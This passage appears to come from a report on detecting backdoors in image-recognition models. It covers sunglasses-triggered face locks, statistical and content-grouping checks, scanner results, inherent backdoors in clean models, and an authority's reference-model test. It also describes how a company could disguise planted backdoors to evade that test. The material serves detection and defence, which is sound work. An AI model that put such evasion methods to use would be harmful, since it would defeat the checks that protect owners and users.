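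People affected by a backdoor in a car may not know that a model was involved. A passenger would notice sudden braking on an empty street but might blame an overcautious system. A pedestrian whom the detector misses never sees its output. By contrast, a householder whose robot carries a kitchen knife to the sofa would notice immediately and would probably remember the knife.

Even a low reporting rate can produce a complaint quickly when activations are frequent. If users report one activation in 1,000, independently of one another, the chance of at least one report among the 593 activations is

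1 − 0.999^593 ≈ 45% a day

and about 98% in a week. A single report says little about the cause, though. It would also reach a support desk that handles complaints about thousands of ordinary errors, and staff would have to connect several reports before they suspected the glasses.

### Grouping images by what they show

Software can look for connections between what images show and how a model behaves by grouping images or errors that share visible content. It uses a second model to record what each image contains, then checks whether the model being tested gives unusual outputs for images containing a particular object.

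In the camera example, 2,100 images a day show eyewear, 100 with the attacker's sunglasses and 2,000 with a lookalike. The backdoor fires on 495 of them. Including the few eyewear images for which the target label is correct, about 24% of eyewear images receive that label, compared with about 1% of the rest. An operator can make this comparison without knowing the correct labels. At an office with only 300 visitors a day, a week's images would include about 44 with eyewear, and about ten of those would be labeled with the director's name.

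Lookalikes make this check much more sensitive, because a program is likely to have a category for glasses but not for the attacker's particular pair. If the backdoor responded only to that pair, about 6% of eyewear images would receive the target label instead of 24%. The check also needs a second model that recognizes the relevant object. That model could easily record a person and an umbrella correctly, for example, but miss the spatial relation between them.

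These figures were calculated rather than measured in tests. Wenger and colleagues tried a related method, Activation Clustering, which compares the activity that images cause inside the network. It found only 41 to 54% of their poisoned photographs, depending on the trigger, and wrongly flagged most of the clean ones. The researchers suggest that real objects used as triggers cause much the same activity as clean photographs. A program that uses a separate model to recognize objects would avoid this particular problem.

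| Check | What the owner needs | Signal in the camera example | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labeled images that resemble daily use | Up to 0.59 points lower | Ordinary variation is larger |
| Errors sorted by label | The same labeled images | About six extra errors per 1,000 images, under one label | The images may contain no lookalikes |
| Label counts | The expected number for each label | 1,587 a day instead of 1,000 | No clean period for comparison |
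| User complaints | Users who see the error and object to it | Up to 593 opportunities a day | The error may benefit the user |
| Grouping by content | A second model that recognizes the object | 24% of eyewear images have the target label | The trigger may fit no category |

### From a strange error to a suspected attack

If the owner discovers that the lock often identifies people in sunglasses as the director, that doesn't prove an attack. The director may be wearing glasses in the enrollment photographs, which was enough to cause the same error in a clean model that Dao and colleagues trained. The lock may also be bad at recognizing anyone whose eyes are covered.

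Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that planted triggers are fundamentally hard to tell apart from ordinary features, because a trigger is one more feature that helps a model to predict a label. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. Every training picture was plausible and correctly labeled, so a reviewer would have found nothing obviously wrong. They also made an ImageNet model with no planted backdoor label pictures of other things "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to them.

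They conclude that every method for detecting backdoors has to assume something about the data or the attack. Some methods assume that poisoned images look different inside the network, and others that the trigger is small, but an object that someone wears can violate both.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by how much one more example changes the model. Let g(k) be the average performance, on images with a given feature, of models whose training data contained exactly k such images. The feature's strength is then

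s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

As an illustration, researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Their detection method approximates this calculation and removes the training images that contain the strongest feature. They report that it works against a range of standard attacks.

The definition measures how strongly a feature influences the model, so it can't show whether someone planted that feature deliberately. The researchers point out that adding a photograph of a rare dog breed also quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. They see no reason for a defense to flag a planted trigger before a stronger innocent feature, since the innocent feature would work better as a trigger. That is reasonable for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether someone tampered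 with it.

Clean models also contain weaknesses that look like planted backdoors. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 40 image models and 14 text models that their developers had trained normally. They searched for patches, filters and other changes that would make a model give most inputs a chosen label, and counted a change only if it was no larger than the trigger in a comparable planted attack. They found 315 such changes, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard network give the same wrong label to 94% of 50,000 test images.

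These weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random 80% samples of the same data, and a patch calculated for one model worked on the others 81 to 96% of the time. Everyday scenes would rarely reproduce such a patch, as with the alternative triggers in the previous section. False accusations are therefore a larger concern than accidents, because finding a trigger with a scanner does not show that anyone planted it.

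Results from the scanner Neural Cleanse show how unreliable such evidence can be. The scanner searches for a small change that forces a model to give one label. Tao and colleagues report that it found 24 of the weaknesses in the clean models. Wenger and colleagues ran it on models with planted backdoors, and it flagged 10% of the sunglasses models and none of the bandana models. An owner who relied on it could wrongly suspect an honest developer or fail to catch a dishonest one.

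Accidental activations can show the owner which object to look for. If the attacker used mislabeled photographs, the owner can search the training set for sunglasses and find photographs of strangers labeled with the director's name, which would be much better evidence of an attack than any scanner result. This doesn't work if the attacker kept every label correct, as Dao and colleagues did, or if another company trained the model and kept the photographs.

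The owner could also fix the error without investigating who or what caused it, but this could help the attacker. The obvious fix is to retrain the model with added, correctly labeled photographs of people in various glasses. Those photographs are counterexamples, like the extra bandanas that Wenger and colleagues used to make their backdoor more specific. The complaints would stop, but the attacker's own pair might still open the door. Only photographs of innocent people wearing the exact trigger, or something very close to it, would directly teach the model to ignore it.

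General retraining isn't reliable either. When Ma and colleagues retrained a backdoored CenterNet to recognize two more kinds of object, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 79%. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a 2022 preprint by Tao, Wang and colleagues, gives a more optimistic assessment of retraining designed to remove such weaknesses, and reports that it lowers accuracy by less than two points. The published version says only that such retraining might remove them to some extent.

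### Ordering a model to test its maker

If the training data cause most natural weaknesses, one solution is to compare a suspicious model with clean models trained on the same data. Berta and colleagues developed such a test for a consumer protection authority that wants to check a company selling model training. The authority poses as a customer, gives the company a dataset and exact training instructions, and checks whether the returned model contains a backdoor.

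The authority doesn't need to know the trigger. It first trains 14 clean reference models and 14 with backdoors. It then runs the company's model and each clean reference model on the same images and measures how much their scores for the possible labels differ. If the median difference exceeds a threshold set using the reference models, the authority concludes that the company planted a backdoor.

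Berta and colleagues measure performance with Youden's J:

J = share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models cleared − 1

A perfect test has a score, J, of 1, and random guessing has a score of 0. In the best settings, the test scored 1.00 on both main image collections. These settings required the company to use adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it. Each score comes from only 28 models, so even a perfect result is consistent with a true J of about 0.80. SODA, Sun and colleagues' detector, scored between 0.07 and 0.64 on the CIFAR-10 models.

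A company that knows about the test can try to evade it. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training backdoored models to imitate a clean model's scores on ordinary images. On a mixture of 25 clean models, 10 ordinary backdoored models and 15 disguised ones, J fell to 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 (43 correct decisions out of 50) with 180. To get these results, the authority had to use the company's model to generate test images that strongly activated a label without resembling its usual pictures. With ordinary test images, J was only 0.39 and 0.48, respectively.

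Results for faces were also weaker. For models that recognize 100 people, J ranged from −0.43 to 0.71, depending on which images the authority used for the comparison. With the generated images, which worked best against disguised models, J was only 0.07. The researchers did not use adversarial training for these models, which may explain some of the difference.

Even a test with a J of 0.72 could produce mostly false accusations. Suppose the test is right about 86% of backdoored models and 86% of clean ones, and one company in 100 plants backdoors. Only about 6% of the companies that fail would be guilty. A carelessly trained model could also fail, because it too would differ from the clean references. Berta and colleagues see this as a minor problem, since customers would also want to know about careless training, but the authority still could not treat a failed test as proof of an attack.

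The researchers created the backdoors in these experiments by adding whole categories of unrelated pictures to one label, such as fruit and vegetables to "horse". A worn object such as sunglasses changes only part of an otherwise ordinary picture, and the study doesn't show whether the test would detect a backdoor triggered by one.

The reference models make the test about 100 times as expensive as training one model, although the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret. The authority must also supply the training data, which rules out services that rely on a company's private photographs. The authority tests a model made to order, so a company that planted backdoors only for selected customers could pass, even if a customer's office door lock still admitted people wearing sunglasses that triggered the backdoor.
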